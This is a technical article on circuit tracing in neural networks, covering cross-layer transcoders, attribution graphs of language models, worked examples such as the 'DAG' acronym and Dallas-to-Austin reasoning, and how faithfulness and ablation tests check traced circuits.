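The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active concepts. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active concept adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is close to a count of the active concepts. It also includes the length of the decoder vectors, so the CLT can't reduce it just by rescaling.

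The largest CLT for the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues mainly studied had 10 million concepts, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes circuits shorter because its concepts can write to many layers. Language models often amplify the same information in one layer after another, and a separate transcoder for each layer turns every repetition into another node. With the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen concepts, which the CLT reduced to concepts in the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark concepts reinforcing each other, but the CLT graph didn't. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the CLT's shorter circuit is easier to read but less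 accurate.

### Making the edges linear

If the CLT simply takes the place of the MLPs, errors build up from layer to layer, and the 18-layer model then predicts the same next token on only about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the original in three ways:

1. The CLT's concepts replace the MLP neurons.
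2. At every layer and token, the model adds back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. If the MLP produced (3, 1) and the CLT produced (2.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2).
3. The attention weights and the denominators used in normalisation keep the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

On this prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. This doesn't prove that it computes the output in the same way, since the error terms would make the outputs match even if the CLT were poor.

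The third change, together with the transcoder, makes the edges linear. A transformer has three main sources of nonlinearity: the MLP neurons, the attention weights and the normalisation. CLT concepts bypass the neurons, and the other two are now fixed, so between one concept and the next the model only adds vectors and multiplies them by constants. If a concept's activation doubles, its direct contribution to every later concept also doubles.

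The weight of the edge from a source concept $s$ to a target concept $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t}\big(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\,W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

The source is in layer $\ell_s$ and the target in layer $\ell_t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ adds up all the routes from the source's token to the target's token, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The weight is "virtual" because no single number in the original model corresponds to it. A single backward pass computes all the edges into one target.

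Suppose a concept for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4 and writes the vector (1, 0.5). An attention head moves half of this vector to a later token, where a concept for "say a word starting with D" reads the stream with the encoder vector (0.6, 0.8). The virtual weight is 0.5 × (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5, so the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If other concepts contribute 0.7 and error terms contribute 0.3, the target's total input is 2 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 3.

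This edge's weight measures how much the source contributed to the target's input. Removing the source can change the target's activation by a different amount. If the target's threshold is 1.5, removing "Digital" lowers the target's input from 3 to 1 and switches it off. The target's activation falls by 3, although the edge's weight was 2. In the original model, removing the source could also change the attention pattern, which the edge doesn't measure.

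### Pruning the graph

The resulting attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To select the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the total influence of each node on every other, through paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

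where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example, "Digital" supplies two thirds of the input to "say D". Suppose "say D" supplies half of the input to the answer's logit, and "Digital" also supplies one sixth of it directly. The influence of "Digital" on the answer is then 1/6 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2.

The default settings keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. For a prompt about an invented "International Advanced Security Group", keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, keeping 80% left 55, and keeping 70% left 27.

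These percentages are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking also uses absolute values, so a node with a strong positive effect and a strong negative effect ranks highly even if the two cancel out.

Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training a transcoder with fewer active concepts. In a joint report by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested combinations of this approach and pruning on GPT-2. For a graph of a given size, they got the best results by training the transcoder with roughly five to ten times as many active concepts as they wanted, then pruning the extra ones.

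### Grouping concepts by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many of which do nearly the same thing. Researchers group similar nodes by hand into supernodes. In the 18-layer model, for example, three concepts respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. For a prompt about an acronym, only the word's first letter matters, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one.

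Grouping is necessary partly because CLT concepts are often narrower than the ideas people want to talk about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no concept that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" concept was active in only some of the contexts.

The grouping affects what the finished diagram seems to show. In another graph by Ameisen and colleagues, the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a concept that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player. The researchers accept such a concept if it plays the right role on the prompt being studied. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked for all their cases.

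### How a model completes "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the invented acronym with "DAG". "DAG" is a single token, so the model has to combine the initials of three words before it writes anything.

The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each word. Concepts for "Digital" activate concepts for saying D in the first position, concepts for "Analytics" activate one for saying A in the second, and concepts for "Group" do the same for the final G. The D and A concepts feed a supernode called "say DA_". That supernode and the concepts for the individual letters support "say DAG", which raises the logit of the answer. Each word's concepts also have direct edges to the logit, and these edges pass only through attention heads.

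Two other groups of concepts contribute to the answer. One is active when the text is inside an acronym, and the other when the acronym has started with N. They help explain why the model writes an acronym at all, and why it doesn't begin again with N.

To test the paths, Ameisen and colleagues set each supernode's concepts to the negative of their original activations. Suppressing a word also suppressed the concepts for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Reversing the activation of "say _A", which contains only one concept compared with six in "say D_", barely changed the answer. It took a change five times as strong to produce a visible effect. Someone who tried only the weaker intervention might have concluded that the node didn't matter.

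The word "National" hardly appears in the graph. The prompt already contains the N, so the model doesn't need to write it. But the model could still use the word to work out the next initial, by matching the N to "National" and attending to the words after it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly through attention, but their method can't confirm this because it freezes the attention weights and so can't show what caused them.

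### Why does attention look where it does?

Freezing attention sometimes hides the most important step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Studies of simpler models have found attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current word and attend to the word that followed it. Here, such a head would find the first "Aunt" and attend to "Sally".

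The same problem arises when the model answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945, but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate separately, by hand, to find three concepts that appear to mark the correct option. Interventions showed that these concepts matter.

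In principle, concepts can explain attention too. The score that a head gives to token $j$ when it processes token $i$ is a product of a query and a key, and each of these is a linear function of the residual stream. If we write the stream at each token as a sum of concepts, each with an activation $a$ and a direction $d$, the score splits into pairs:

$$(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) \approx \sum_s \sum_t a_s\,a_t\; d_s^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_t$$

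Here $s$ ranges over the concepts at token $i$ and $t$ over those at token $j$. The formula leaves out constants and reconstruction errors. Suppose the concept "the current word is Aunt" has an activation of 2 at the final token, the concept "the previous word was Aunt" has an activation of 3 at "Sally", and the head's weight for this pair is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for "Sally". The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, so the head attends to "Sally" only if the other words score lower.

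Ameisen and colleagues proposed this approach but did not include it in their graphs. The number of concept pairs grows quickly. With 100 active concepts at each token, each head has 10,000 pairs for every two tokens. Several heads may also share one task, so explaining each head separately could be misleading.

Since then, researchers have proposed ways to include attention, but developers of open tools have been slow to adopt them. Lindsey and colleagues mention one extension of attribution graphs that accounts for attention, which they say nobody had yet reproduced on openly available models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 work on the problem by Kamath et al. and by Draye et al. Their own software still freezes attention, but they plan to use Draye et al.'s approach in it.

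### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph describes a single prompt. A graph for 36 + 59, for example, doesn't directly show how the model adds other numbers. But part of each edge is the same on every prompt. When information passes only along the residual stream, the virtual weight is simply the product of what one concept writes and what the other reads:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

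These weights are hard to use as a circuit because millions of concepts share the same stream, so almost every pair has some connection. Some of these pairs are never active together, so their connection never affects anything. For one concept that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest virtual weights led to concepts with no clear relation to games.

Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by taking into account how often two concepts are active together:

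$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many tokens. If the two concepts are never active together, the result is zero, however large the virtual weight. With this formula, many more of the top connections for the games concept made sense. However, the formula also removes some real connections. If one concept always silences another, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a score of zero.

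A simpler remedy is to study a narrow task. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only concepts active on at least ten of 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, concepts for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 fed concepts for a sum that ends in 5.

### Cost and tools

Training a CLT takes a lot of compute because each concept needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with 16 layers, a concept in the first layer needs 16 of these vectors. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

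| Model | Concepts | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | About 1 million | 300 million | 136 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | About 210 (estimate) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | About 3,844 (estimate) |

Storage is also a problem, because saving the original model's activations once is faster than recomputing them throughout training. The saved activations for the Llama run took up about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about four terabytes by rounding the numbers and compressing the files, although the rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

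Researchers can instead train a separate transcoder for each layer, which takes much less computing. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally captured more of the model's computation than per-layer transcoders, even with about the same number of parameters, but the per-layer version was not dramatically worse. Once a transcoder is trained, anyone can reuse it to draw graphs for new prompts.

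Several open tools now trace circuits. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote *circuit-tracer*, which at first supported Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model with per-layer transcoders. It has since added Qwen3-4B and cross-layer transcoders. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released another tool, Attribute. On Neuronpedia, users can draw a graph without installing software, and they had made more than 7,000 by the time Lindsey and colleagues wrote their report.

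CLT-Forge, the library by Draye and colleagues, also covers the earlier steps. It trains the CLT, collects the text that activates each concept, and can use a language model to write the labels. It then passes the CLT to *circuit-tracer*, which computes and prunes the graph.

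## What does a circuit show that an attribution map leaves out?

In a simple kind of network, an attribution map and a circuit come from the same sum. The circuit keeps the terms separate, while the map adds together all the terms that start at the same pixel. The map therefore leaves out only how each pixel's total splits into those terms. Attention and imperfect concepts make the difference harder to state exactly.

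### The map as a sum over paths

Consider a network without constants whose hidden neurons all use ReLU, the function that replaces negative totals with zero. For any one photograph, each neuron is either on or off. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) represents this pattern with a mask $M_l$ for each layer, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. If $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, the output is

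$$f(x) = W_n M_{n-1} W_{n-1} \cdots M_1 W_1\,x$$

A small enough change to the photograph leaves every mask as it was, so the gradient is the same product of matrices without the $x$ at the end. Multiplying out the matrices gives one term for each path from pixel $i$ to the output:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p\,:\,i \to f} x_i \prod_{e \in p} w_e \prod_{j \in p} g_j$$

Here $p$ is a path, $w_e$ is the weight of one of its edges, and $g_j$ is 1 if hidden neuron $j$ on the path is on and 0 if it is off. A path through a neuron that is off contributes nothing, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes in its version of this expansion. The left-hand side is gradient times input, so a pixel's score on that map is the sum of its contributions along all paths whose hidden neurons are all on.

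The scores also add up to the output. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* from the fact that multiplying every pixel by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. (Doubling all the pixels doubles every activation but doesn't switch any neuron on or off.)

In the freight car example, the path through the graffiti neuron contributed 7.5 to the painted patch's score of 9.5, and the path through the container neuron contributed the other 2. A classifier with those two contributions swapped would give the patch the same score, so a reader can't work out each path's contribution from the score alone.

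A real network has too many paths to list. With ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each, there are 10<sup>20</sup> paths from every pixel to every output. A backward pass avoids listing them by adding up, at each neuron, everything that comes back from the layer above and passing on only the total. This makes the map quick to compute, but it discards the information about which paths contributed to each total. A concept circuit keeps the totals separate at the nodes a researcher cares about. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) stays closer to the individual paths by explaining a decision with selected sets of hidden units that form paths to it.

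### Where the equality breaks down

Most real networks have constants, or biases, and each of them starts paths of its own. The full identity for a ReLU network is

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

where $b$ lists all the biases. When *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked this identity numerically, the two sides differed by about 6 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, which is rounding error. The second term can be the whole output, as it was in the saturated example, where gradient times input gave both inputs a score of zero.

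Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no choice of map fully fixes this. They want the map to depend only on the linear formula that the network follows around the input, and to contain enough information to recover the output. No map with one score per input can do both for every piecewise linear function, because a linear formula with $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a constant, while the map has only $D$ scores.

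Integrated Gradients, for instance, has the second property but not the first. In one of Srinivas and Fleuret's examples, the function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1. At (4, 4), $x_1$ scores 10 and $x_2$ scores 6, but at (1.5, 1.5) they score 2.5 and 3.5. The ranking flips even though the function follows the same formula at both points and is more sensitive to $x_1$. Their solution is to score every neuron's bias as well. This is a step towards a circuit because it scores internal nodes, but it doesn't include the edges between them.

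In language models, attention causes a larger gap between the map and the graph. An attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, while the gradient of the original model also passes through them. Suppose one word sets an attention weight of 0.5, another word supplies a value of 4, and the output is their product, 2. With the weight fixed, the graph has a single path, which carries 2 from the second word. Gradient times input gives 2 to each word, for a total of 4, so the map includes the first word's influence and the graph omits it. In the "DAG" example, a gradient map of the original model could in principle have registered the word "National", which hardly appears in the graph.

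Error terms are another obstacle because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards stops at an error term without reaching a word. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the words of the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 37%.

A weaker equality does hold inside the local replacement model. Each active concept's activation is the sum of its incoming edges, so the answer's logit is the sum of the contributions along all paths from the words, the error terms and the constants. Adding up the paths that start at each word would give that word a score, but the resulting map would describe the replacement model, with its attention frozen, and could differ considerably from a map of the original model.

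The graph has also lost some routes already, because the matrix $J$ in the formula for an edge is itself a sum over paths:

$$J = \sum_{p} \prod_{i} \pi_i$$

Each step $\pi_i$ either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through one attention head, which multiplies the vector by an attention weight and that head's matrix. An edge in an attribution graph sums over heads, so if one head contributes +2 from "Digital" to "say D" and another contributes −2, the edge is zero. The graph therefore hides the contributions of individual heads, just as an attribution map hides those of individual concepts.

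### The same map from two networks

Two small networks with inputs that are never negative show how much can disappear in the sum:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$$

Both networks compute $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. At the input (1, 1, 1), gradients, gradient times input and LRP all give both networks the map (1, 1, 1). So do occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Only the second network has a hidden unit that $x_1$ and $x_2$ share.

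| Intervention | Output of the first network | Output of the second network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Set $x_1$ to 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Set $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate the hidden unit that $x_1$ feeds | 2 | 1 |

The two networks give the same output whenever all the inputs are zero or above, but ablating the shared unit distinguishes them. This cuts the second network's output from 3 to 1, and ablating any single hidden unit in the first network doesn't have that effect.

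Implementation invariance is the axiom that networks with identical outputs must have identical maps. If negative inputs are impossible, the two networks agree on every possible input, so any attribution method that satisfies the axiom must give them the same map and can't reveal the shared unit. The axiom is still reasonable for a method that describes how the output depends on the input.

The difference in structure matters for two reasons, even when the outputs agree. First, it affects how easily an engineer can repair a network. Suppose $x_1$ measures graffiti and $x_2$ measures wheels. Deleting one unit removes the graffiti's influence from the first network, but the same edit to the second also removes the influence of the wheels. Second, the inputs may not stay within the expected range. At (1, −1, 1), the first network gives 2 and the second gives 1. Two classifiers that agree on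 every test photograph can likewise differ on photographs from a new camera, and examining their internal structure may help engineers anticipate this.

### Two routes that cancel

Now suppose that a single input excites two hidden units, one with a weight of +3 to the output and the other with a weight of −3:

$$y = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

At $x = 1$, both units are active. One path carries +3 and the other −3, so the map gives the input a score of 0. A circuit shows both paths. Ablating the negative unit raises the output from 0 to 3, and ablating the positive unit lowers it to −3.

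The map is correct here, since the output is 0 for every value of $x$. It gives the right answer to someone who only wants to know whether painting over a patch would change the label. But it doesn't show that the output is 0 because two units cancel each other. If another cue in a different photograph switched off the negative unit, the same patch would raise the score by 3. A developer who retrained or edited one of the two units could also upset this balance.

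Something similar happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, concepts for adding 4 and 5 have two effects with opposite signs. By default they push the model to write 9. Because other concepts indicate that a multiplication is still to come, they also set off later steps that use 9 as an intermediate result. One score for each digit would blend the push towards the wrong answer with the contribution to the right one. (The two effects don't cancel exactly in this case, so the scores need not be zero.)

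### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A circuit in a language model is often most valuable for showing a concept that the prompt never mentions. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

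The attribution graph has a two-step path to the answer. Concepts for Dallas activate concepts for Texas, and the word "capital" activates concepts for saying a capital. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" concepts promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut that skips the Texas step, so the model seems to use both strategies at once.

The effects of suppressing parts of the graph matched the graph's predictions. Suppressing the Dallas concepts weakened the Texas concepts but hardly changed the "say a capital" concepts, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" concepts left the Texas concepts active, and suppressing the "say a capital" concepts made the model continue with something other than a capital.

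The researchers then replaced the intermediate step. They collected the concepts for California from a prompt about Oakland, then suppressed Texas in the Dallas prompt and activated California in its place. The model then output "Sacramento". Concepts for places that aren't US states also worked in some swaps, but the researchers had to inject them more strongly, which may mean they fit less naturally into this circuit.

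A good word-level map for the same prompt would probably have shown that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered. It could not have shown Texas, because it only scores words in the prompt. It also could not have settled whether the model had memorised the answer or worked it out through Texas, since "Dallas" would score high either way. Changing the prompt to "Oakland" wouldn't settle it either, because a model with a memorised list of cities and capitals would also answer "Sacramento". The informative experiment keeps the prompt the same and changes the model's intermediate step.

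Other researchers have since found the same pattern across many prompts in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) built 100 prompts of this form, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. They had another language model, GPT-5 mini, group the concepts in each graph, and its groups included one for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained the concepts for that step, but GPT-5 mini missed them.

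GPT-5 mini was also given the prompt and the likely answers, which may have biased its labels toward a state or a country. The interventions are better evidence. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group's activation raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered the prompt correctly.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tested the swap itself, also on a Gemma 2 model, for every ordered pair of US states. It reports that the swap succeeded for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs, far too many for coincidence. For the rest, the model didn't give the new capital. These failures could come from the shortcut, badly chosen concepts or an intervention of the wrong strength, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

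### A diagnosis that nobody mentioned

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should check for. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

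The graph contains concepts for preeclampsia, a word that doesn't appear in the prompt. These concepts get their strongest input from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure and then the remaining findings. They activate concepts for the symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis. A second group of concepts represents disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which could explain the pain instead.

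When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia concepts, the concepts for its symptoms switched off too. The model then suggested asking about reduced appetite, which is common in the alternative disorders. This result suggests that the preeclampsia concepts were important and that the symptom concepts they activated helped determine which symptom to ask about.

An attribution map might well have highlighted "30 weeks gestation" and "162/98". A doctor could correctly guess from these words that preeclampsia was behind the answer, but the diagnosis would have come from the doctor, not the map. The same map would fit a model that had only learned to associate pregnancy and high blood pressure with questions about eyesight, and such a model might do worse on an unusual case. The alternative diagnosis would be even harder to guess, since the same few words about pain support both diagnoses.

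Lindsey and colleagues point out that this is a textbook case. A circuit isn't always this informative. In another of their examples, a man has fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model recommends asking about chest pain. Chest pain would help distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The graph contains concepts for both conditions, but the researchers could not tell from it whether the model had compared them. They found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the cases that worked.

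### What circuits discard

A circuit leaves things out as well, and how much depends on how researchers build it.

| Format | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | The net effect of each part of the input | Intermediate steps, and routes that cancel |
| Full gradients | Scores for the inputs and for each neuron's bias | Connections between neurons |
| Image circuit merged over patches | Concepts and their connections | Location, and opposite effects at different patches |
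| Image circuit with a pixel map for each concept | Concepts, their connections and the location of the evidence | The routes from the pixels to each concept |
| Attribution graph of a language model | Concepts, their connections and their positions in the text | The causes of attention, inactive concepts, and the content of error terms |

In image models, the main information a circuit loses is location. Chen and colleagues merge a concept's patches into one node and add up the edge weights, so the result doesn't show whether the graffiti was on the wagon or on a wall behind it. The sum can also hide opposite effects, as an attribution map does. If graffiti on one patch raises a "freight car" concept by 3 and graffiti on another lowers it by 3, the merged edge has a weight of zero. Chen and colleagues prune the graph after merging, so such a connection could be missing from the finished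 circuit.

Overlaying a concept's activation on the photograph recovers only some of this information, because attention may have moved the evidence to the active patch from another one. Kim and colleagues give each node its own attribution map, which scores every pixel for its contribution to that concept's activation rather than to the final label. For the freight car, the graffiti node would have a map of the paint and the wheel node a map of the wheels. This combines the strengths of both formats, but each node's map is still a sum over paths and can be wrong in the same ways as a map for the final label.

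Attribution graphs of language models don't need to merge positions, and the position of a concept can be informative in itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found concepts for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these concepts altered the rhyme only if the researchers did it at the line break. In 25 other poems, they injected a planned word there, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. A map for "rabbit" would probably give credit to "grab it", where the rhyme comes from, but it has no way to show a plan that the model formed at a position with no word on it. (The researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.)

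Standard attribution graphs also leave out inactive concepts, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has concepts for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, concepts for a familiar name suppress them and the model answers "Basketball". For the invented name Michael Batkin, they stay active and the model declines to answer. A graph for the Jordan question would normally omit the suppressed concepts because they contribute nothing to the output. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing the two prompts, then added them to the graph by hand.

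In the worst case, error terms hide what triggered a model's decision. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, and the graph showed concepts related to refusal. But almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. An occlusion map of the original model would at least have given those words a score.

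## How is a traced circuit checked against the model?

A traced circuit is a hypothesis, because researchers calculate its edges from gradients or from a replacement model, and either can misrepresent the original model. To check the circuit, they switch off parts of the original model and see whether the output and the intermediate steps change as the circuit implies.

### Faithfulness and completeness

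Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Marks and colleagues calculate it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures the behaviour, usually as a difference between two logits. $m(N)$ is its value for the full model, $m(C)$ its value with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value with every component ablated.

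In the freight car example, the "freight car" logit was 3 higher than the "trailer truck" logit. Suppose this difference is −1 with every component ablated and 2.2 with only the circuit intact. Then the faithfulness is (2.2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.8. Some papers don't subtract $m(\varnothing)$, which would give 2.2 / 3 = 0.73 for the same circuit.

Completeness comes from the opposite experiment. Researchers ablate the circuit itself and leave the rest of the model intact:

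$$c(C) = \frac{m(N \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If this lowers the difference from 3 to −0.2, the completeness is (−0.2 + 1) / 4 = 0.2, so a fifth of the behaviour remains without the circuit. A lower score is better, because a high score means the circuit leaves out parts of the model that contribute to the behaviour.

A circuit can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose the output is $\min(1, a + b)$, and the concepts $a$ and $b$ both have an activation of 1. A circuit that contains only $a$ has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But ablating $a$ also leaves the output at 1, so the completeness is 1 as well, the worst possible result. (A circuit with only $b$ gets the same scores, so two circuits with nothing in common can fit equally well.)

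Faithfulness can also exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that push against the answer, because the circuit alone then favours the answer more strongly than the full model does.

Attribution graphs rarely come with either score. Ameisen and colleagues report a "completeness score", but it measures how much of the input to a graph's important nodes comes from concepts instead of error terms. They didn't measure how much of the output their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting concepts, such as one for "this is a maths problem".

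### What should replace the missing parts?

Replacing a component's activation with zero removes everything the component contributed. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over similar prompts, which removes only what is particular to the prompt being studied. Resampled ablation replaces it with the activation from one other prompt, which removes only what differs between the two prompts.

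An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. The output is the sum of two components, one inside the circuit and one outside:

| Component | This prompt | Average | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Outside the circuit | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

The full model's output is 7. The same circuit then has three different scores:

| Ablation | Everything ablated | Only the circuit intact | Faithfulness |
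|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | 4/7 = 57% |
| Mean | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2/2.5 = 80% |
| Resampled | 1 | 5 | 4/6 = 67% |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that real circuits are just as sensitive. Their main case was a circuit in GPT-2 Small that Wang et al. had worked out by hand. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang et al. had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the details of the test:

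| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resampled instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the mean | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Ablating edges at specific token positions gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because that test best matches Wang et al.'s hypothesis.

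The last row of the table concerns how results from different prompts are combined. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4 / 4.5 = 89%, while averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75% and 200%, gives 138%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but differ from it on many prompts.

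There isn't always a correct ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, so they knew how it worked. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every text of the same length. Zero ablation removes this information, so the edge counts as essential, but resampled ablation replaces it with identical information, so the edge makes no difference.

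Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit finders on two such models and concluded that none fully recovered the true circuit. But the finders used resampled ablation, while the "true" circuit was based on zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resampled ablation for both, all three finders recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what the circuit has to explain. For the sentence about John and Mary, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model write a name at all, while mean ablation requires only the parts that pick the right name. Both tests are reasonable, but a claim that a circuit is "87% faithful" means little until we know which one the researchers used. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same, so scores from different papers are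 rarely comparable.

### Testing the edges

A circuit can reproduce the model's output even if some of its edges are wrong. When researchers ablate only the nodes outside a circuit, the nodes inside keep all their connections to one another, including any that the circuit leaves out. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend edge ablation for any circuit that specifies individual edges.

To check an attribution graph, researchers can change one group of concepts in the model and measure the effect on the others. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph has one path from the name to basketball, and another from "plays" and "sport" to concepts for naming a sport. Suppressing either the name concepts or the sport concepts had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the other group. This supports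 the claim that the paths run in parallel.

A direct edge between two concepts almost automatically passes a test that suppresses the first and measures the second, because with the attention weights fixed, the effect of one on the other is just a multiplication. Checking whether the effect continues through the model is more informative. If concept A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, suppressing A should weaken both B and C and make the word less likely.

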